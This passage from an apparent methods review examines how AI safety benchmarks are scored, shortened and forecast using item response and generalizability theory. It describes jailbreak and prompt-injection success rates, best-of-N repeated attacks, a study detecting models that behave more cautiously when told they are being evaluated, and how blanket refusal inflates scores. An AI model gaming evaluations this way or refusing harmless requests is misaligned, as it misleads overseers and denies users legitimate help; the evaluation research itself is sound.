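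Researchers first applied IRT to capability benchmarks. tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) cut leaderboards to between 1% and 3% of their items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) added adaptive testing. They estimated item parameters from the results of 102 AI models and used those parameters to track other models during training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their scores were less noisy than those from random items and better predicted results on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the items.

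Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, estimated several abilities for each AI model instead of one. After 16 adaptively chosen items, they could predict a model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

### Fixed items and random items

The standard way to fit an IRT model treats respondents as random draws from a normal distribution and gives each item its own fixed difficulty. This suits an exam board that wants to reuse its questions with new pupils. But De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, points out that the aim in measuring people is usually to learn how the same people would do on new items, while the results of this approach generalise to new people answering the same items.

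When evaluators score a new AI model on a safety benchmark, they normally hold the item parameters fixed, as Hofmann and colleagues do. The resulting standard error would apply to other prompts with the same known difficulties, but it doesn't cover prompts whose difficulties nobody has measured. It therefore can't be used as a margin of error for what NIST calls generalized accuracy.

De Boeck's alternative gives each person a fixed ability and treats item difficulties as draws from a normal distribution. The crossed regression treats AI models and prompts in the same way. De Boeck fitted both versions to the answers of 316 students to 24 questions about verbal aggression. The variance was about 1.9 between students, 1.28 between questions and 2.89 from everything else. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between people:

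- items fixed: 1.90/(1.90 + 2.89/24) = 0.940
- items random: 1.89/(1.89 + (1.28 + 2.89)/24) = 0.916

The error variance rises by 44%, but reliability falls only slightly because the students differed a lot. If the variance between students had been 0.2, reliability would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.54. Under the Rasch model, the extra error affects estimates of how safe a single AI model is, but cancels out when models are compared on the same prompts.

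De Boeck argues that written items can count as a sample because item writers work from a concept of what they want to test, and this concept defines the population. Huang, Luo and Cai (2022) extended the random-item approach to rating scales, which would suit harm scores from 1 to 5.

Holding item parameters fixed also ignores the error in their estimates. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that the standard errors in their comparison of two leaderboards exclude this uncertainty. The method for measuring uncertainty in IRT presented in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it estimates the uncertainty in abilities while holding difficulties fixed, and vice versa.

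### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest item response analysis of safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected replies from 192 AI models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, mostly harmful requests. One benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, contains harmless requests that look harmful, and rewards models for answering them.

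The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then looked for fewer underlying traits, or *factors*, that could explain how these estimates vary together across the 134 AI models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The eight benchmarks therefore don't measure a single trait called safety. The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but support for a third depends on the statistical criterion used.

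The first factor is how strictly an AI model refuses requests. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 with each other, but each correlates at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests. AI models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An AI model can therefore raise its score on most of these benchmarks by refusing more of everything.

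Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the other two factors truthfulness and contextual harm, but describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not validated traits. There is a reason for caution in how the benchmarks score replies:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and (reversed) OR-Bench-Hard | AI judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier or similarity measure |
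| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

The three factors correspond exactly to three kinds of scoring. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, much like HarmBench, but it shares a factor with a health benchmark that also uses phrase matching. The factors may therefore partly reflect differences between scorers, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell found to be large. Applying every scorer to every set of prompts, as they did, would help separate the effects of the scorers from those of the prompts.

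The factors also matter for combined scores. In a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the scores partly cancel out because refusing more requests tends to raise the first two and lower the third. Using 25 adaptively chosen items, the researchers reproduced the ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average consistently measures strictness. It counts refusing harmless requests as a good result, so an AI model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

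### Unstable discriminations

The researchers needed the two-parameter model because item discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. A likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, on seven. The researchers attribute the BIC result to the size of this penalty when a benchmark has hundreds of items but only about 170 AI models.

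Individual discriminations are hard to estimate with so few AI models. Suppose the 100 safest AI models in a study all refuse a certain prompt and the other 70 all comply. A larger discrimination always fits this perfect split better, so the estimate grows without limit, even though another group of AI models might split less neatly. Choosing the prompts with the highest estimates therefore tends to select those whose discrimination is most overestimated.

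To measure the problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the AI models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked how much of their discrimination remained in the other. They then repeated this with *regularisation* (here, priors that make extreme values less likely), which has an effect similar to partial pooling.

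| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Even with priors, the best-looking items lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent discrimination.

Noise in the replies and scores adds to the uncertainty. When the researchers collected replies from the same services again, the typical service got a different score on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The main dataset has only one reply per AI model and item, which isn't enough to separate out this noise.

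### How much a short test saves

About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this as a cost reduction of 97% to 99%. Ten random items would give the same reduction, but choosing them adaptively lowered the error by 18% to 34%. Since the error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, ten adaptive items were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better at estimating scores on five of the eight benchmarks.

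Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found a similar pattern on six benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten AI models, fitted the two-parameter model to the others, and measured how well a short test reproduced the full ranking of those ten. The table gives the shortest adaptive test that reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

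| Benchmark | AI models | Items | Items needed | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

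(The SafetyBench correlations are for tests of about 3,000 items, the longest that the researchers tried.)

On AIR-Bench, a test of six adaptively chosen items uses 99.9% fewer items than the full benchmark, but 38 random items reached a correlation of 0.93 and would still use 99.3% fewer. On SafetyBench, adaptive testing beat random selection only on very short tests and fell far behind on longer ones, even though the item discriminations vary widely, which Spagliardi and colleagues expected to favour adaptive testing. Errors in the item parameters, which were estimated from only 29 AI models, may be part of the reason.

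Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate AI models whose scores are all near the maximum. In the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 AI models had safety scores above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. Much of this separation comes from the logit scale. Even without IRT, converting scores of 95.7% and 99.9% to logits gives 3.1 and 6.9. Estimates near the top are also the least certain. If a model fails on one of 1,000 prompts, the Wilson interval for its failure rate is 0.02% to 0.56%, which spans more than three units on the logit scale.

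### Detecting unusual response patterns

A fitted IRT model also gives the probability of each AI model's whole pattern of replies. Passing hard prompts while failing easy ones is unlikely, and in human exams it can be a sign of cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this idea to detect AI models that behave more safely when they know they are being tested. They told the models that an evaluation was under way and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some.

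At a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary AI models, the method caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest harm category, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase made it cautious. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious on every prompt, because such a model looks like an ordinary safe one. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. The researchers tested only models that followed instructions to behave in these ways, and a model trained to hide the difference could be harder to catch.

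### Few respondents, many of them related

Human tests often have thousands of respondents and a few dozen items, while AI benchmarks, where the respondents are AI models, usually have far more items than respondents. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations show that errors in item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the errors takes four times as many AI models. Adding prompts makes the ability estimates more precise, but not the item parameter estimates. Asking the same AI models again reduces noise but doesn't add respondents.

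Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic item parameters and abilities from six benchmarks and simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using three IRT models and four estimation methods. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true values. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or when abilities weren't normally distributed, as when a few models are much safer than the rest. Both situations are common in practice.

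Many AI models are also close relatives, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) started with 1,000 AI models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct ones, in 50 combinations of family and size. The paper considers this harmless for item parameters and reports a correlation of 0.99 between difficulties estimated from two random halves of the AI models. But a random split puts members of the same family in both halves, so the agreement doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new family. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related AI models can violate the assumption of independent respondents behind their standard errors for item parameters.

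The same concern applies to the safety studies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose their test sets at random, and at least 36 of their 192 AI models come from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral. Their short tests may therefore be less accurate for a model from a new developer. Holding out all of one developer's models at a time would be a more demanding check. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that item parameters describe a particular group of models and aren't properties of the prompts themselves.

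### From rankings to absolute safety

IRT is designed to find differences between respondents, but a safety decision often depends on how frequently and how badly a single AI model fails. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, objects that IRT changes what a benchmark measures. Under the two-parameter model, two AI models with the same score can get different ability estimates, because failures on highly discriminating items count for more. Suppose models X and Y are tested on the same 100 prompts and each fails on ten. X fails on requests for insults, which have a discrimination of 2, and Y fails on requests for weapons instructions, which have a discrimination of 0.5. Y gets the higher ability estimate even though its failures are more dangerous, because the weights reflect how well prompts separate AI models and ignore harm.

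Before fitting, researchers remove prompts that every AI model passes or every AI model fails. Prompts that every model passes don't help to rank the models, but they are evidence that some attacks fail. Prompts that every model fails may be the most important ones in the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items, including some without valid replies. Removing under 4% of the items can't have changed average scores much, but a red team would still want to see any prompts that had worked on every model.

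Short tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts concern one dangerous topic, and a new AI model fails on all 20 but nowhere else. A random test of 25 prompts has a 60% chance of including none of them. If every earlier AI model had refused those 20 prompts, a test built with IRT would never include them, because they would have been removed for lack of variation. The new AI model could get a perfect score on the short test even though the test still ranked the other AI models accurately.

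Short tests are therefore better suited to frequent checks during development, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest as one use. For a release decision, a team can still use IRT to compare AI models, but it should run the full benchmark and report the raw failure rate for each type of harm.

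## Dividing the variance and choosing what to collect more of

Adaptive testing makes better use of prompts, but a team with money for more data could also hire more raters or sample more replies. *Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers developed for tests with several tasks and markers, is a way to compare these options. The analyst first names the *object of measurement*, meaning whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, which in red-teaming is usually the AI model. Anything else the team could have chosen differently, such as the prompts or raters, is a *facet*.

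A *generalizability study* estimates a variance component for the object, for each facet and for their interactions. A *decision study* then uses those components to predict how reliable a different design would be. The components are much like those of the crossed regression, except that generalizability theory usually uses raw scores instead of logits, and it treats the AI models as random draws to estimate how much they vary.

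### Error that reorders and error that shifts

Prompt and rater effects shift every AI model's scores together, while their interactions with the AI model can change the order. Suppose every AI model gives S replies to each of P prompts, and R raters score every reply. The error that can reorder the AI models, called *relative error*, has variance

σ²(prompt-by-model)/P + σ²(rater-by-model)/R + σ²(reply)/(PS) + σ²(rating noise)/(PSR)

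*Absolute error* also includes what shifts all the AI models together, so it adds σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(rater)/R. Relative error is the right one for a ranking, and absolute error for a claim such as "the average harm score is below 2". Each has its own coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(AI model) / [σ²(AI model) + relative error]

dependability coefficient = σ²(AI model) / [σ²(AI model) + absolute error]

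Both run from 0 to 1. If the generalizability coefficient is 0.7 and another team repeats the study with new prompts and raters, the AI models' averages in the two studies should correlate at about 0.7.

### Twice the prompts, raters or replies

Suppose a pilot study with harm ratings from 1 to 5 gives these variance components:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| AI model | 0.05 |
| Prompt | 0.60 |
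| Rater | 0.10 |
| Prompt-by-model interaction | 0.40 |
| Rater-by-model interaction | 0.04 |
| Reply | 0.30 |
| Rating noise | 0.50 |

The current design has 100 prompts, one reply to each prompt and four raters who score every reply, which gives 400 ratings per AI model. The team can collect up to 800 per model. The next table gives the relative error for each way of doubling the ratings, in thousandths of a squared point.

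| Design | Prompt-by-model | Rater-by-model | Reply | Noise | Total | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 0.73 |
| 200 prompts | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 14.1 | 0.78 |
| 8 raters | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 0.80 |
| 2 replies per prompt | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 16.1 | 0.76 |

Doubling the raters helps most, even though the rater-by-model variance is the smallest component, because each component contributes its variance divided by its number of levels. The study has only four raters, so the rater-by-model variance contributes 0.04/4 = 0.010. The prompt-by-model variance is ten times as large, but the study averages it over 100 prompts, so it contributes only 0.4/100 = 0.004.

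If the team had instead spread the original 400 ratings over 20 prompts and 20 raters, with the same variance components, doubling the prompts would cut the relative error most, by 47%. Doubling the replies would cut it by 21% and doubling the raters by 4%.

As with success rates, new prompts always help more than an equal number of extra replies to existing prompts. But this comparison assumes that cost depends only on the number of ratings. If good prompts are expensive to write and an automated judge scores the replies, extra replies may help more for the same money.

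The case for more raters is even stronger for absolute error. The current design has a dependability coefficient of 0.50. Eight raters would raise it to 0.62, while 200 prompts would raise it only to 0.54.

### The ceiling with a single judge

With one rater, the rater-by-model variance stays at 0.04 however many prompts the team adds, so the generalizability coefficient in the example cannot exceed 0.05/(0.05 + 0.04) = 0.56. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured this ceiling on 350,000 judgments by AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the coefficient for a single judge drawn from a panel of nine could reach at most 0.60. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges.

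The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. The nine included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80 and the number needed fell to five. The ceiling also depends on the task. When the judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one, they almost always agreed on the order of the systems, and the ceiling was 0.99. But these comparisons were biased by answer order, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

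Any generalizability coefficient also depends on how much the AI models differ. If the variance between AI models in the example were 0.50 instead of 0.05, the current design's coefficient would be 0.96, even though the measurement would be no better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore recommends reporting the smallest gap between two AI models that would count as significant, 1.96 × √(2 × relative error), which is 0.37 points in the current design.

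### Gringras's study of scaffolds

Developers often wrap an AI model in a *scaffold*, software that may let the model use tools or divide a task among several copies of it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 replies. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

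Two scaffolds changed the overall safety rate by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because splitting up a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options. There were also large interactions between scaffold and model. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered the safety rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

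Gringras dropped Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy results, from the generalizability analysis. That left five AI models, four ways of running them (direct use and the three scaffolds) and four benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between AI model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, so the ranking of the AI models depended heavily on the benchmark.

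A decision study projected that the coefficient would rise from 0.251 to 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. Nearly all of that gain comes from the added benchmarks. A coefficient of 0.251 means that the relative error variance is about three times the variance between AI models. If all of that error came from the choice of benchmark, tripling the number of benchmarks to twelve would make the two variances equal and raise the coefficient to 0.50 without any new scaffolds. Under the same assumption, reaching 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks.

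### Why five AI models are too few

The number of replies doesn't determine how precise the coefficient is. Its numerator is the variance between AI models, and Gringras had only five from which to estimate it. Their overall safety rates were:

| AI model | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.8% |

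Four of the five AI models are within four points of each other, so most of the evidence that the AI models differ in general comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Gringras computed the interval with a bootstrap that resamples the five AI models. About 33% of resamples (0.8⁵) leave out Claude Opus 4.6, and the differences that remain are small enough that the choice of benchmarks could explain them.

A standard formula for normal data gives a similar interval, from 0 to about 0.91. With 20 AI models and the same coefficient, the interval would still run from 0 to about 0.67. The estimate also changed with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini 3 Pro, and 0 before Gringras applied the study's exclusions. Gringras rightly concludes that the data don't support using a single combined safety score to decide whether to release an AI model,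 but they don't show that such a score is useless either.

### Judges as the largest source of error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies the same theory to the average score from an automated pipeline. Its regression has effects for the test item, the wording of the instructions, the temperature and the AI judge, plus interactions between pairs of these and two terms for remaining noise. Items and wordings are random effects because the conclusions are meant to cover all the items and wordings that someone might have used. Judges and temperatures are fixed effects because researchers choose them deliberately.

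The safety example uses 36 prompts from AILuminate, another MLCommons benchmark. Four AI models answered them, which gave 141 usable replies, and three AI judges scored each reply under five wordings of the instructions. These were the main sources of variance in the average score:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
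| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording | Under 0.5% |

In this example and one on political attitudes, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the correct ones. The decision study projected that three judges and three wordings, with no repeated runs, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Using all five wordings and running everything eight times would raise the cost to 120 times that of a single judge and wording, and reduce the error by only another 5%.

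More data can make the usual intervals less trustworthy. In a simulation using real votes comparing chatbots, intervals based on one judge and one wording covered the panel's average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Coverage fell because the extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion rather than the panel's average.

The paper calls the judges fixed, but its margins of error include the judge variance divided by the number of judges, as if the judges were a sample. It acknowledges that these margins are too wide for a claim about one fixed panel. Three judges are too few to estimate the variance well for a claim about judges in general, so the 43.8% estimate is very uncertain.

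The largest share of the variance is also mostly absolute error, since a judge's severity cancels out of comparisons between AI models. A ranking would need a separate term for judges who favour particular AI models, which the regression does not have.

The variance shares can't be carried over to other tests. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. The shares also depend on which outcome is measured, as in the creative tasks that Haase and colleagues studied. A team therefore needs to run its own small pilot study before dividing up its budget.

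### How fixing a facet raises the coefficient

An analyst can raise a generalizability coefficient without collecting more data by making a narrower claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows this with simulated scores for 120 language learners' written requests. The requests are the object of measurement, and the facets are four wordings of the instructions and three AI judges. The variance between requests is 1.089, and the relative error is 0.079, of which 0.051 comes from differences in how the judges rank the requests.

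If the three judges stand for any competent AI judge, the coefficient is

1.089/(1.089 + 0.079) = 0.93

If the claim concerns only these three judges, their particular preferences are part of what the scores measure. The 0.051 then moves from the error to the numerator:

(1.089 + 0.051)/(1.089 + 0.079) = 0.98

Both figures are correct, but they support different claims. The gap can be much larger when a study uses a single configuration. In the same data, repeated runs of one judge with one wording agreed at 0.93, while the generalizability coefficient for a single score from one judge and one wording was 0.74.

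The same step would raise Gringras's coefficient from 0.251 to close to 0.9 if the four benchmarks are treated as fixed, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. The study therefore measured the five AI models' average on these particular benchmarks fairly reliably. The lower figure reflects how reliably the order of the AI models would carry over to other benchmarks.

### Four agent benchmarks with no agreement

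*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings directly by running 12 AI models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target.

They summarized the agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average. For the 11 AI models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). The table shows some of the reversals, as rates of unsafe behaviour:

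| AI model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe AI model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 AI models scored zero on it and the other scored 2%. With only 11 AI models, W would have had to reach 0.46 to be significant, so the result doesn't rule out modest agreement.

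Small panels can also produce patterns that disappear when more models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven AI models between AgentHarm and a test of recognising safe behaviour in agents' records, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

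### Poor measurement or several kinds of safety

Benchmarks may give conflicting results because they measure safety badly or because they measure different things. The generalizability coefficient can't distinguish these explanations, since both problems contribute to the interaction between AI model and benchmark.

Wang and colleagues argue that disagreement is expected when benchmarks target different behaviours, and doesn't make any of them invalid. For example, an agent can refuse a user's harmful request and still obey a hidden instruction in an email. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which both measured compliance with harmful requests, agreed much better. Their correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge, though the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Gringras's four benchmarks also have little in common, and none of them measures resistance to attacks. The item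 response analysis likewise found more than one factor behind safety scores.

Consistency within a benchmark is limited evidence that its results are genuine. Li and colleagues found that four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces ranked the AI models similarly, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.92, and they take this as evidence that the 100% attack success rates are genuine. The agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a scoring fault common to all the workplaces would also produce it.

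A better check compares two correlations. If privacy is a distinct kind of safety, two benchmarks' privacy prompts should rank AI models more similarly than one benchmark's privacy prompts and its prompts on other harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell made this comparison for 13 AI models:

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
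| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

For the last three categories, the benchmark mattered more than the harm it was supposed to measure. That fits poor measurement better than distinct kinds of safety, although two benchmarks may also use different definitions of "privacy". As reported earlier, swapping scorers changed the results too, but small changes to one judge matter less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge's instructions on six AI models, and the rankings correlated at 0.89 on average. Most reversals were among AI models in the middle of the ranking, where Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found the most instability.

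Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same problem on a larger scale, with 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that they had grouped under one concept often ranked the models quite differently, and benchmarks that shared a format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks that shared a concept. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark that Gringras used, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other measures of bias. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several dimensions.

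Both explanations therefore have some support, and they call for different remedies. If a benchmark measures its subject badly, developers should repair it or average it with others on the same subject. If the benchmarks measure different kinds of safety, each kind needs its own score, because averaging the benchmarks hides the differences. To find out which applies, a team can test each kind of safety with several differently built benchmarks, treating the kinds as fixed and the benchmarks within each kind as random. A low coefficient within one kind would point to poor measurement or a concept that is too broad. High coefficients within kinds, along with disagreement between kinds, would point to distinct kinds of safety.

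## Predicting what untried prompts will do

Variance components describe how much the tested prompts differ, but attackers will write new ones. A red team may want to forecast the average success rate over new prompts, the success rate of the worst prompt an attacker will find, or the share of new prompts that usually succeed. The average matters most for frequent and fairly mild harms such as insults, where the damage grows with the number of bad replies. The worst prompt matters most for harms such as weapons instructions, because attackers can share one prompt that works. The share of prompts that usually succeed determines how many an attacker has to try. If it is 1%, someone who writes prompts at random needs about 100 to find one that usually succeeds.

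A regression with random effects implies a figure for all three quantities, but the data support some of these figures much better than others. The objection that random effects describe averages, while safety depends on extremes, is therefore partly right.

### What the fitted bell curve implies

In Van Doren and Ford's regression, described earlier, a typical prompt against Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a logit of −3.54, and the standard deviation between prompts is 1.92. If new prompts come from the same bell curve, the curve serves as a *predictive distribution* for them. (A full predictive distribution also includes the uncertainty in the mean, but this raises the standard deviation only from 1.92 to 1.93.)

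About 95% of new prompts would then have success rates between 0.07% and 56%. The 95% interval for the typical prompt is far narrower, from 1.8% to 4.4%. Testing more prompts would narrow that interval, but new prompts would still vary as much as before.

A prompt succeeds more than half the time if its logit is above 0. The mean logit is −3.54 and the standard deviation is 1.92, so 0 is 3.54/1.92 = 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. If logits follow a bell curve, about 3% of new prompts should lie beyond that point. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the most successful of 1,000 new prompts should have a logit near −3.54 + 3.24 × 1.92 = 2.7, or a success rate of 94%. The average success rate over all new prompts is about 9%.

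The share of strong prompts also determines the chance of finding one. If 3.3% of prompts usually succeed, an attacker who tries 100 new ones will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.967^100, or about 96.5%. The regression therefore describes extremes too. It predicts that even the safest AI model in the study has prompts that nearly always break it.

### How far the forecast depends on its assumptions

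The forecast assumes that the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, where there are few prompts to check it. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, a tenth of the prompts succeeded 80% of the time and the rest 2.2% of the time. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation on the logit scale would put only 1.7% of prompts above a success rate of 50%, but the true share is 10%.

It also assumes that the new prompts are of the same kind as the old ones, but an attacker who knows which strategies work will use them more often. The −3.54 figure gives equal weight to each attack strategy and to prompts with and without images. According to the same regression, a typical text-only role-play prompt has a logit of about −2.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 11% of such prompts would succeed more than half the time. For prompts with an image that tell the AI model to ignore its instructions,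 the typical logit is about −5.6 and the share is 0.2%.

The third assumption is that the standard deviation is the same for all four AI models. The regression gives each prompt a single effect, and much of the evidence about its size comes from the more vulnerable AI models. The standard deviation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be quite different. The next table varies the standard deviation and adjusts the typical prompt to keep the average at about 9%.

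| Standard deviation between prompts | Average success rate | Prompts that succeed more than half the time | Worst of 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1.92 | 9% | 3% | 94% |
| 3.00 | 9% | 6% | 99% |

A forecast can therefore match the observed average and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the share of strong prompts. Van Doren and Ford's data are not enough to determine that share, because they kept only one reply for each pairing of prompt and AI model.

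### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also send the same prompt many times, so a small chance of success per attempt can become a large chance of at least one success, as in the earlier example of 392 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% success rate, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. This calculation treats attempts as independent, and they caution that it may not hold when requests differ in difficulty.

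Suppose instead that a tenth of prompts succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 90 attempts on each prompt, nearly all of that tenth have succeeded at least once, so the share of all prompts that have done so is about 10%. For a given average, differences between prompts always reduce this share, because a second success on the same prompt doesn't increase it.

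In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the results of a few attempts to predict the results of many. They assume that the probability of success per attempt follows a beta distribution across requests. The share of requests for which all N attempts fail is then roughly proportional to N^−α, where α is one of the distribution's two parameters. If α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts would multiply this share by 10^−0.4, or about 0.4. For example, if all of the first 100 attempts failed for 40% of requests, all 1,000 would fail for about 16%.

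A test of the method used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two AI models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points and a largest error of 6.1. A simpler method that took each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.0 points on average. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times can never succeed.

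The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

This is good evidence for extrapolating by a factor of ten. Going much further is riskier because a beta distribution doesn't allow for requests that never succeed, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues also note that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests and may differ for another.

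A harmful request can succeed without a jailbreak if it is repeated enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five AI models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

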